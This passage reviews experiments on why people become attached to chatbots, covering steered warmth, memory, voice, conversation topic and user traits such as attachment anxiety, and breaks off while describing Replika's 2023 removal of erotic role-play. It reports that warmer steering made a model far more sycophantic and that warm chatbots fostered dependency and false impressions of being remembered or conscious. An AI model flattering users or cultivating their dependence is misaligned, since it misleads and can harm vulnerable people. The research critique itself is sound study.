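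## Trials lasting days or weeks: relationship-seeking, memory and voice

A bond takes time to form, so the most useful experiments on design have people talk to an assigned chatbot for days or weeks. Three of them are large. Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth, its memory and the topic of conversation over four weeks. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested memory over five days. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the type of conversation over four weeks.

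### Setting warmth with a number

Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Each layer of the model represents every piece of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a list of the same length, a *steering vector*, that would make replies warmer when they added it to the activations at one layer and colder when they subtracted it. They collected about 16,000 pairs of replies written by language models. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely.

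The steered chatbot runs on *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the model's ordinary activations, *v* is the steering vector, and λ sets the steering strength. At λ = +1 the chatbot strongly seeks a relationship, at 0 it behaves as Meta released it, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

Users can talk a chatbot out of instructions about how warm to be. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as that of a close friend or a mere tool, instructed chatbots moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones moved by less than a quarter of a point. The vector therefore blocks one way users can change the chatbot they were given. The unsteered version lacks this protection, so the main comparison excludes it and is between the average of the two warm settings and the average of the two cold ones.

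That choice makes the effect of warmth look larger than it would in a comparison between two ordinary products. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28. Replacing such a model with a neutral one would change the chatbot's behaviour much less than the trial did.

The vector also changes many behaviours at once. A warmer setting brings more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, signs of interest in the user and flattery. On tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the model's score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, slightly beyond the range in the trial. Some of the attachment may therefore come from hearing agreement rather than from anything human-like. If so, part of the effect could remain even if a developer removed every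 claim to have feelings.

### What warmth and topic changed

The 2,028 participants were British adults, broadly representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and about 90% continued to the end. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British government policy. The table gives the average effects in points out of 100, all statistically significant:

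| Outcome | Warm rather than cold chatbot | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | None reported |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
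| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |

Warmth raised every questionnaire measure of attachment. Because the researchers randomly assigned chatbot warmth, this is good evidence that a developer's choices can make the same kind of person more attached. Usefulness doesn't seem to explain the effect, since participants rated warm and cold chatbots as equally helpful.

The increase in separation distress is modest, however. Average distress across all versions was above 40 points, so people with the cold chatbots also reported a fair amount of sadness. That sadness shouldn't all be attributed to projection, because the cold versions also conversed fluently, and people may have been sorry to lose a paid daily task, which 93% of them said they had enjoyed.

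Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where participants also liked the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that robots can cause when they look almost human. A simpler possible explanation is that people find an effusive stranger tiresome. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the researchers fitted a curve to only five settings. But if the shape is right, making an extremely affectionate chatbot somewhat more restrained could increase its users' attachment to it.

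Warmth also changed what people believed about AI in general. A month with a warm chatbot raised participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings by 4.93 points. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session, and the effect a month later was 0.88 points and not significant. A researcher who measured these beliefs at the start of a later experiment would attribute them to the user, although an earlier chatbot had helped to form them.

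### Topics that users normally choose

In ordinary use, people who are distressed or lonely probably talk about their feelings more than others do, so a survey that finds more attachment among them can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues could separate them because they assigned some participants to talk about feelings and others to talk about other topics. Emotional topics increased reliance about three times as much as warmth did, and the gap in reliance between the two topic groups widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the last. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts more than doubled.

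Part of the effect on reliance may come from the questionnaire, which counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance. A conversation about sleeping badly is much more likely to produce advice to act on than a debate about tax policy. The political conversations were also an unusual control, because the chatbot always argued for one side. Participants in both groups picked from menus of 25 topics, so they had some say in how personal the conversation became.

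Warmth generally had more effect than topic on how people felt about the chatbot, while topic had more effect on what they told it and used it for. These effect sizes can't be converted into shares for the company and the user, because they depend on how far apart the researchers set the alternatives. A policy debate may differ more from a talk about one's marriage than a warmth setting of +0.5 differs from one of −0.5.

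The user doesn't entirely choose the topic, either. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people never set out to get emotional support from a chatbot. For example, a worker complains about a colleague while asking for help with a tense email, and the chatbot responds with sympathy. The worker brought up the colleague, but the developer influenced whether the reply would focus on the email or the worker's feelings.

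Shi and colleagues support this with a further result from Fang and colleagues' trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues:

| Assigned conversations | Change in preference for AI | Change in preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | +11.6% | −10.3% |
| Any topic | +9.5% | −5.4% |
| Non-personal topics | Negligible | Negligible |

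Ordinary exposure to the chatbot was not enough to shift where people look for support, although the researchers conclude that it was. People with non-personal topics also talked to the same model every day, and their preferences hardly moved. People seem to have needed to discuss personal matters with it, or at least to be free to do so. They may have learned that it was better at this than they expected, which would be a reason to go back to it but not yet a bond.

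Shi and colleagues also stress that ChatGPT had no special emotional design in this trial, which is true in that nobody had told it to act as a companion. But the typical general-purpose model of 2025 was already warmer than the neutral setting in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a colder model.

### Attachment grew while liking fell

Participants found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because participants came to find the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A company that tests designs only in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much its users will like a warm chatbot later.

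By contrast, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between *liking* something and *wanting* it. People can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships as attachment deepens, but they are concerned because the sense of connection faded too.

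The growth in distress is hard to interpret because most of it came in the final week. Participants rated their sadness every Friday. On the first three Fridays they faced only a weekend's break, but on the last they were losing the chatbot for good, so the same bond could produce a higher score. This doesn't undermine the difference between warm and cold chatbots, since both groups lost theirs at the same time.

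The choice to say goodbye gives only partial support. Overall, 44% of participants said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had used the chatbot once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. Moderately warm chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest ones also got more than expected, so the averages for warm and cold chatbots did not differ. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% for the other versions, perhaps because some had hoped it would say something kind.

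Neither warmth nor memory had a detectable effect on emotional or social health after the month. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over time. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have done a little harm, or people may have gained something from the political ones. A comparison with the single-session study favours the second explanation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one study or the other.

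### How many people showed signs of dependency

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's course over the month. They drew a trend line for liking and another for separation distress, and sorted people by whether each line rose or fell:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Separation distress fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

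They regard the 23.0% as showing signs of dependency. The number needed to harm was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference in risk of 1 in 23, or about 4.3 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). We can't tell from this figure which of the 23 people the design affected, which matters in lawsuits.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on average distress. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of each line, so a person whose liking barely fell counts the same as one who came to detest the chatbot. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in risk and gave a *p*-value of 0.025. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold. The pattern also partly repeats the average trends, because warm chatbots started with more appeal to lose.

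Emotional topics also had a number needed to harm of 23. For warm chatbots and emotional topics together, compared with cold chatbots and political topics, it was 11. The combined figure would be about 11 whether or not the two reinforce each other, because when groups are of equal size, two main effects always add up to the difference between having both factors and having neither. In the invented example earlier, the main effects of 15 and 20 points added up to 35 despite a large interaction. Here, 4.3 and 4.3 percentage points make 8.7, or about one person in 11 or 12. Kirk and colleagues say that the effect "strengthens considerably" when the two are combined, which a reader could easily take to mean that they reinforce each other, but the combined figure can't show this. Testing whether warmth does more when people talk about their feelings would require comparing its effect on emotional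 topics with its effect on political ones.

### Memory

The two large trials that tested chatbot memory found surprisingly little effect. Memory seems like an obvious cause of attachment, since users can hardly build a shared history with a chatbot that keeps no memory of them between conversations. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory across emotional conversations for this reason.

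In Kirk and colleagues' trial, half of the chatbots received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, with instructions to use them, and the other half started afresh every day. When participants rated whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations, the average was 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory didn't make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful. It moved people's view of the chatbot about 3 points towards "friend", a fifth of the effect of warmth, and raised the impression that AI is conscious by 4.53 points. Most of its other effects were null.

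Akbulut and colleagues focused their trial on memory. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of the previous days' conversations. A second group's chatbot had a profile based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand, covering details such as their personality, hobbies and recent life events. The third group's chatbot had no information about the user. The second group is useful because it separates the effect of having information about a person from the effect of having a shared past with them.

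Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and it rose in all three groups. The averages were nearly identical, at 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the profile and 4.16 with neither, but five days is a short time to build a shared history. The margin of error for the growth rate is also wide enough that memory could have made closeness grow up to 50% faster.

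The growth is hard to interpret because everyone had five sessions, so there was no randomly chosen group with fewer for comparison. The daily topics also became more intimate, moving from the values people look for in a relationship to a time when somebody hurt them and a difficult conversation they need to have. People might have felt closer on the fifth day because of what they were discussing. Still, the result conflicts less than it seems to with Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which the feeling of being understood declined. That trial took its first measurement at the end of the first week, by which point the DeepMind trial was already over, so closeness may grow for a few days and then fade.

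Memory may have led people to reveal more. A language model counted the personal details in the transcripts, and the count rose by 0.156 a session in the group without personalisation and by an additional 0.096 a session in the memory group. Participants did not report deeper or more intimate conversations. The increase in disclosure was one of many exploratory results, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so it needs repeating. Even if it holds up, it wouldn't necessarily indicate a stronger bond, because a chatbot that remembers yesterday's quarrel gives its user an occasion to say how the quarrel ended.

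Both personalised chatbots, including the one with memory, also had several paragraphs of instructions on how to tailor their replies, which the third chatbot lacked. On the first day, before there was anything to remember, people in the memory group were already less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may be the cause. The instructions also told the chatbot to use what it knew discreetly and not to mention that it had a summary. A companion app that openly brings up past conversations might affect people differently.

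The two kinds of personalisation unexpectedly had different effects. Over the five days, people with the memory chatbot or the plain one became less comfortable asking other people for advice. People with the profile chatbot did not, and by the end they were significantly more comfortable consulting an expert than the plain chatbot's users were. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a large file of facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to use it in place of a person, but they didn't test this.

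### The illusion of being remembered

Some people felt that a chatbot remembered them when it didn't. Among participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm chatbot rated it 13.2 points higher on seeming to remember earlier conversations. A warm reply such as "That sounds like you" implies that the chatbot knows the user, even when it has no memory of them. If warmth already makes people feel known, that may be one reason real memory added so little. A rule against storing conversations would therefore not stop a chatbot from seeming to know its user.

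A small study suggests that users' relationship with a chatbot also affects how well they think it remembers them. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked for about five minutes a day, over ten days, with a voice agent that searched its records of earlier conversations and opened each session by referring to the last one. The memory system was the same for everyone, but how well students thought the agent remembered them depended partly on how familiar it had felt, how much they had enjoyed talking to it and how freely they had confided in it the day before. Students who felt well remembered tended to confide more the next day, and confiding went with greater enjoyment.

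So the feeling of being remembered may be partly a result of closeness, although most designers see it as a cause. The evidence is weak, because Sumida and colleagues had few participants and assigned nothing at random. Their measure of memory also combined two questions, whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it understood the user. The second is close to a question about the relationship itself, so the measure was bound to show some connection with closeness.

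An average effect near zero could also hide good and bad effects that cancel out. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of companion apps and other chatbots about the chatbots' memory. One user liked it when her companion asked whether the batch of jasmine she had made had dried yet. But she was annoyed when it asked "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another user was annoyed when he wanted an iced drink and his companion told him not to have anything cold, because of a preference he had once mentioned. The companions had remembered accurately in both cases. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that trials should record how a chatbot uses its memory as well as whether it has one.

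Both large trials tested adding memory to a new chatbot, but neither tested removing it from a chatbot that someone had confided in for a year. That loss could hurt the user a great deal even if memory contributes little to closeness in the first month.

### Voice, time and heavy use

Fang and colleagues ran the main long trial of voice. They randomly assigned 981 participants to type to ChatGPT, to speak with a version that had a neutral voice, or to speak with a version that had a more engaging voice. They separately assigned each participant to one of the three types of conversation that Shi and colleagues compare, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

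After four weeks, neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned voice and conversation type did affect how the chatbot and its users behaved in the conversations.

With roughly 330 people in each voice condition, a large effect is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. The very low dependence scores and the adjustment for first-week scores could also have hidden an effect. The results are therefore reassuring about using a general-purpose assistant for five minutes a day, but they are much weaker evidence about a companion app that talks to its user for an hour every night.

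The null result for conversation type is compatible with the effects of topic in Kirk and colleagues' trial because the two trials measured different outcomes. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt emotionally dependent, while Kirk and colleagues asked whether they had used the chatbot's advice and wanted to discuss more problems with it. Talking about personal matters may make people more willing to turn to a chatbot without making many of them feel dependent on it.

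An early version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage disappeared among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The early finding relied on how long people chose to use the chatbot, so comparing the heavy users of each voice undoes the random assignment.

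Across all conditions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and more dependence. This correlation is the trial's best-known finding. Heavy use could have made people dependent, dependent people could have used the chatbot more, or a bad month could have caused both. The researchers could have learned more by also randomising time, for instance by closing the chatbot after five minutes for half of the participants.

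The findings about users are also correlations. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. These attitudes may have come from the conversations, so we can't simply assume people had them before the trial. A general tendency to become attached to other people is more likely to have been there beforehand, and the early version of the paper linked it to greater loneliness at the end of the month.

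### Design, exposure and the user

The three trials provide very different kinds of evidence about the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Yes, in one trial | More attachment on every questionnaire measure |
| Memory | Yes, in two trials | No clear effect on closeness, and perhaps more disclosure |
| Voice | Yes, in one trial | No significant effect on emotional dependence |
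| Topic | Yes, in two trials | More reliance, but no significant effect on emotional dependence |
| Number of sessions | No | Closeness grew over five days, and distress rose over four weeks |
| Extra time | No | Heavier users were more dependent |
| Users' traits and attitudes | No | Trust and social attraction went with dependence |

Of the features developers control, warmth seems most likely to cause attachment. The trials provide little evidence that memory or voice adds much in the first few weeks, and nobody has tested the effect of a name for that long, although all three are easier to list in a regulation than warmth is.

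Exposure probably matters, but mostly in combination with other factors. Kirk and colleagues' two studies each assigned warmth at random. After a month of daily use, warmth had raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 points. A month after a single session, the difference was 1.29 points and not significant. Belief that AI is really conscious followed the same pattern. Either one conversation is too little for warmth to have these effects, or the effects wear off when people stop. In both cases, the design needs repeated use to have a lasting influence, so the effect can't be attributed to design or exposure alone.

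The user's part remains the least certain because researchers can assign a topic but not loneliness or a readiness to see a person in a machine. Differences between people were large. Participants who chose to say goodbye had reported about 30 points more separation distress than those who left at once, five times the average difference between warm and cold chatbots. Some of that gap reflects the designs people were assigned and how their conversations went, and the rest could come from almost anything about the participants themselves.

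## Studies of which users become attached

To find out why people respond so differently to the same chatbot, researchers measure their traits, give everyone the same product, and see who responds most strongly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did this with 183 adults. They randomly assigned each person to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle and a mini crossword, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. In total, 155 people finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group.

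### The wish for company

On the first day, before they knew which task they would get, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company "right now". They also filled in a 20-item loneliness questionnaire. In three later surveys, they rated how conscious and lifelike Replika seemed, and how capable they thought it was of feeling things such as pain or love, planning, and acting morally.

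People who wanted company on day 1 saw Replika as more human over the next three weeks (ρ = 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing Replika as human (ρ = 0.03), though with only 78 people the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.19 and 0.25, so a weak link remains possible. Being lonely is different from wanting company. Guingrich and Graziano point out that people who have been lonely for years may distrust others and have little wish to engage with anyone, while someone with plenty of friends may badly want to talk on a given day.

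Some participants also attributed mental states to the word games. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that they saw the game as an opponent. This is about as close to pure projection as a study is likely to get, although players may have been thinking of the person who wrote the crossword. The wish for company did not predict how much participants attributed mental states to the games (ρ = 0.07). A standard test for comparing two correlations shows that a gap as large as that between 0.40 and 0.07 would arise by chance only about three or four times in a hundred. People who want company therefore seem to see minds specifically in things that can keep them company, which makes this a joint effect of the user and the product. However, if nearly everyone rated the word games very low, no trait could have predicted the ratings well.

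Other research on loneliness is mixed. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) confirmed in 178 people an earlier finding that lonelier people attribute more human traits to things like an alarm clock that runs away from the sleeper. It also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. This second finding is especially useful here because the researchers changed something about the user while the gadgets stayed the same. However, *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three Chinese studies in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see robots as human, especially if they were interested in interacting with robots.

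Loneliness may matter more for who starts using a chatbot than for how human people find it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and those who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. A survey of companion-app users might therefore find many lonely people even if loneliness doesn't strengthen the response to a given chatbot. In the Replika trial, loneliness couldn't affect who used the chatbot because the researchers decided who would use it.

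Using the chatbot may also have increased people's wish for company. After one and two weeks, Replika users wanted company more than people who played word games did (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). The groups did not differ on the first or last day, so the effect seems to have been temporary.

### From the wish for company to social effects

Participants also rated how harmful or helpful their daily task had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. On average, using Replika made no significant difference to these ratings, loneliness or general social health compared with playing word games. But people who saw Replika as more human reported a larger impact (ρ = 0.52), and generally a more positive one.

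Guingrich and Graziano then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether two things are linked through a third. A one-point stronger wish for company was associated with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism. Among people who wanted company equally, each point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.30 points more reported impact. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect link of 0.16, out of a total link of 0.29 between the wish for company and impact. They estimate that 57% of the total link runs through anthropomorphism, and conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's social lives.

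The trial randomly assigned who got Replika, but not who wanted company or saw a mind in the chatbot, so the mediation analysis rules out other explanations no better than a survey would. An imaginative person might both see Replika as human and get more out of talking to it. The effect could also run the other way, since the same surveys measured anthropomorphism and impact. Someone who feels that a chatbot has helped them with their family may come to see more of a mind in it.

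The word games give a more specific reason for doubt. In that group, each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.31 points more reported impact, almost exactly the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in Wordle is unlikely to change how people get on with their relatives. More likely, some people give stronger answers to every question, which would raise their impact scores because the measure counted distance from the neutral answer in either direction.

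A better test would change people's beliefs about how human the chatbot is, for example by describing the same chatbot in different ways, and then measure whether their relationships change. Even this would show only the effect of that change in belief, and the descriptions may also alter other things, such as how much people expect the chatbot to help.

### Twenty predictors and seventy-eight people

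Guingrich and Graziano also looked for the combination of 29 first-day measures that best predicted who would see Replika as human. The measures included personality, self-esteem, mental health, age, sexual orientation and attitudes to AI. A stepwise regression, which adds and drops predictors to improve the fit, kept 20 and explained 75% of the variation.

The 75% figure is much too high. If all 29 measures had been random numbers, a regression using all of them would still have "explained" about 38% of the variation among 78 people, because with so many predictors some will match the outcome by luck. The 75% is corrected for the number of predictors in the final model, but not for the selection of the best-looking 20 from a longer list. Some results also look odd. Better social health went with seeing Replika as more human, while better social competence and self-esteem went with seeing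 it as less human.

The second model used LASSO, a more conservative method that shrinks the weight of every predictor. The amount of shrinkage is set by testing predictions on people left out of the calculation. The model kept six predictors and explained about 35%. Five of the six were beliefs about AI or attitudes to it, such as whether AI can act on its own or is conscious. People who already think AI is conscious could be expected to say so about Replika three weeks later.

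The sixth predictor was the wish for company. Guingrich and Graziano call it central because it stayed in both models, but its weight fell from 0.42 in the first to 0.03 in the second, while the weight of a positive personal attitude to AI hardly changed (0.23 and 0.25). The simple correlation of 0.40 is better evidence that the wish for company matters than its presence in the second model.

Neither 75% nor 35% is the user's share of responsibility, since everyone in this analysis had the same product.

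### Differences between countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared users on a much larger scale in their ten-country study of GPT-4o. They found that 68% of users considered the model somewhat or completely humanlike. The countries fell into two groups, with an average rating of 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

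The gap of 0.69 points is nearly twice the effect of all the human-like features in their later experiment. Several problems make it hard to conclude from this that users' backgrounds might matter more than design. The researchers formed the two groups after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap. People in some countries may also be readier than others to choose high numbers on any scale. And the chatbot answered in each user's own language, so an Indonesian and a German did not use quite the same product. GPT-4o may sound more natural in some languages than in others, or have a different manner.

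People in countries more culturally distant from the United States tended to give higher ratings, but with only ten countries the correlation of 0.52 was not significant. There was also no simple division between East and West, as Japan and South Korea were among the countries where people found GPT-4o less human. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports on research by Folk, Wu and Heine, who asked people about hypothetical chatbots. Both results could be right, since people can be open to a chatbot's company without thinking it resembles a person.

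In the ten-country sample, men and women gave similar ratings of how human the chatbot seemed, as did people who had used AI a lot or a little before. Ratings rose with age, peaked at around 50 according to the fitted curve, and then fell, so young people in this sample were not the most likely to see the chatbot as human.

When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, they mostly pointed to features of the product, such as the flow of the conversation or how authentic it seemed (mentioned by 18%). These answers are limited evidence for the importance of design. The researchers had asked what *about the AI system* gave this impression, so participants had little reason to mention their own mood or needs. People also don't always know why they react as they do.

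### Attachment style and personality

People who anthropomorphise more seem to feel closer to chatbots. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Folk, Heine and Dunn, which found that people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise felt more socially connected after talking to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who saw the AI as more humanlike also reported more attachment. The first finding is closer to evidence about projection, because it concerns a person's general tendency rather than their impression of one chatbot.

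A person's style of attachment to other people may be an even better starting point, because it doesn't depend on any view about machines. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 regular ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. They measured anxiety about rejection and avoidance of intimacy with statements about romantic partners, such as "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner". In scales that ask about attachment to the chatbot itself, the cause and the effect can overlap, and asking about partners avoids this problem.

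| What users reported about ChatGPT | Users with more attachment anxiety | Users with more avoidance | Extra variation explained by the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | More | No clear difference | 13.5% |
| Trust in its information | More | Less | 10.8% |
| Feeling more capable | More | Less | 6.1% |
| Changes in how they write, learn or communicate | More | No clear difference | 4.6% |
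| Worry about relying on it too heavily | No clear difference | No clear difference | 2.0%, not significant |

Attachment anxiety and emotional engagement had a correlation of 0.40. Engagement here means finding it easier to confide in ChatGPT than in people, feeling relief afterwards and feeling understood. This is closer to attachment than ratings of human-likeness are, but it leaves out distress at losing the chatbot.

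In 105 users' chat histories, anxiously attached people also used more emotional words and said "I" and "me" more often, though they didn't send more messages. Most of what they wrote was still about homework, technical problems and other practical matters. The researchers classed 13 of 100 messages from ten of the most anxious users as self-expression, compared with 7 of 100 from ten of the most avoidant. One of the anxious users' messages was "Can you please love me?", while the avoidant users' examples were more like asking what they would look like as a cartoon character. With only ten people in each group, one person could account for much of the difference.

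Wang and colleagues recommend treating anxiously attached people as a vulnerable group. Their evidence supports paying attention to these users, but doesn't show that the anxiety caused the engagement. Some participants had been using ChatGPT for up to three years by the end of the study, and attachment styles can still change in young adults. The study also included only frequent ChatGPT users, so it doesn't show how many anxious people had tried it and lost interest.

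PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes research by Heng and Zhang, who found that attachment anxiety was more strongly linked to problematic use among people who tend to see AI as human-like. Both the anxiety and this tendency are traits of the user, so the effects of different user traits may not simply add up.

There is less evidence on personality. Huang and Lan (2025), in *Personality Meets the Machine*, found that neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods) and openness to new experiences were related to how intimate Chinese users felt with their AI companions. According to Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, people who scored higher on either trait felt closer. The researchers suggest that users high in neuroticism value a companion that is always there, while those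 high in openness enjoy the experiment and don't need the companion to be real.

The survey had 103 participants, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27, and it would often have missed weaker ones. Its measure of intimacy also included trust and "addiction", which the researchers interpreted partly as daily habit. Average intimacy was low, and users complained that their companions sounded formal or repetitive. Poor design may therefore have limited how close users felt, even though they had chosen a companion app.

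### Do human-like cues affect some users more?

To learn whether removing a human-like feature would protect the users most prone to attachment, researchers have to assign the feature at random and test whether its effect depends on a trait measured beforehand. This takes far more people than most experiments have. Suppose a human-like design makes users feel closer to a chatbot by a third of a standard deviation on average, and the more predisposed half of users respond twice as strongly as the rest. An experiment would need about 290 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 2,600 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the two halves. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the obvious place to look for such a difference, because it came fairly close to that size, with 2,028 participants, and sorted them beforehand by whether they wanted a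 human-like assistant.

The closest experiments so far are much smaller. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) had each participant talk to two versions of a chatbot for about ten minutes each. In the first experiment, one version wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. In the second, one wrote like an extrovert and the other like an introvert. Participants then rated how similar to each chatbot they felt, how distant from it and how understood by it, and whether they would chat with it again. More anxious people felt relatively closer to the anxious version, and more extroverted people to the extroverted one.

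These experiments do test whether a cue's effect depends on the user, and they are more sensitive because each person tried both versions. But with 89 and 97 people in the final analyses, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more between a trait and the preference for one version. Participants in both experiments also described their own personality after the conversations, so someone who had just enjoyed talking to an anxious chatbot might have been more willing to call themselves anxious.

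The third experiment, with 100 people, corrected this by measuring personality first. As mentioned earlier, its participants tended to prefer a chatbot that imitated their own personality to one with the opposite personality. But most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious, so the opposite chatbot would often have been disagreeable and careless, which hardly anyone likes. A fairer comparison would be with a chatbot that imitated another participant's personality.

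All of these chatbots also wrote like a person chatting with a friend. Castiello and colleagues varied what kind of person the chatbot resembled, while debates about design are mostly about how human-like a chatbot should be. The study's results suggest that a company could strengthen users' bonds with its chatbot by matching it to them, but they don't show that people who readily see minds in machines respond more strongly to a name, a voice or an expression of feeling.

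Tests of other user characteristics have produced no consistent result. The synthetic voice in Cohn and colleagues' study had similar effects on users of every generation. The difference between Brazil and Japan in the six-country experiment is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared a relational style of conversation with a transparent one, which makes clear that the chatbot is a machine. Adolescents found the relational chatbot more human-like, likeable and trustworthy and felt closer to it, though they thought both styles equally helpful. They also preferred it more often than parents did. The adolescents who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent chatbot or liked both.

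Briefly looking at two chatbots could not have caused the adolescents' family difficulties, so the difficulties must have come before the preference. This makes it plausible that warm language appeals most to adolescents who lack warmth elsewhere. But they may prefer the relational style without being more strongly affected by it. The style might make a struggling adolescent and a contented one feel closer to a chatbot by the same amount, and only the struggling one might care enough about closeness to choose a chatbot for it.

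Even a large experiment might include few people who become strongly attached. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, a follow-up survey was answered by 65 people who had used Replika and 65 who had played word games. Only 14 of the Replika users had gone on using the app, and six were still using it, compared with 26 of the word-game players. Six people are far too few to show how devoted users differ from others. Researchers may do better to screen many people who have never used a companion and invite those who most want company. People recruited from companion apps have already chosen a human-like chatbot, and might dislike a plain one simply because it isn't what they are used to.

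## What happens with real products

Companies sometimes change chatbots that people are already attached to. Researchers can treat such a change as a *natural experiment*, an event they don't control that alters one possible cause and leaves the others mostly unchanged. Users' loneliness and tendency to see a person in a machine hardly change overnight, so if many users start grieving on the day of an update, the update is the likely reason. Researchers can also use these events to study people who have used a chatbot for months or years, whom trials rarely include.

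### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with subscribers now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

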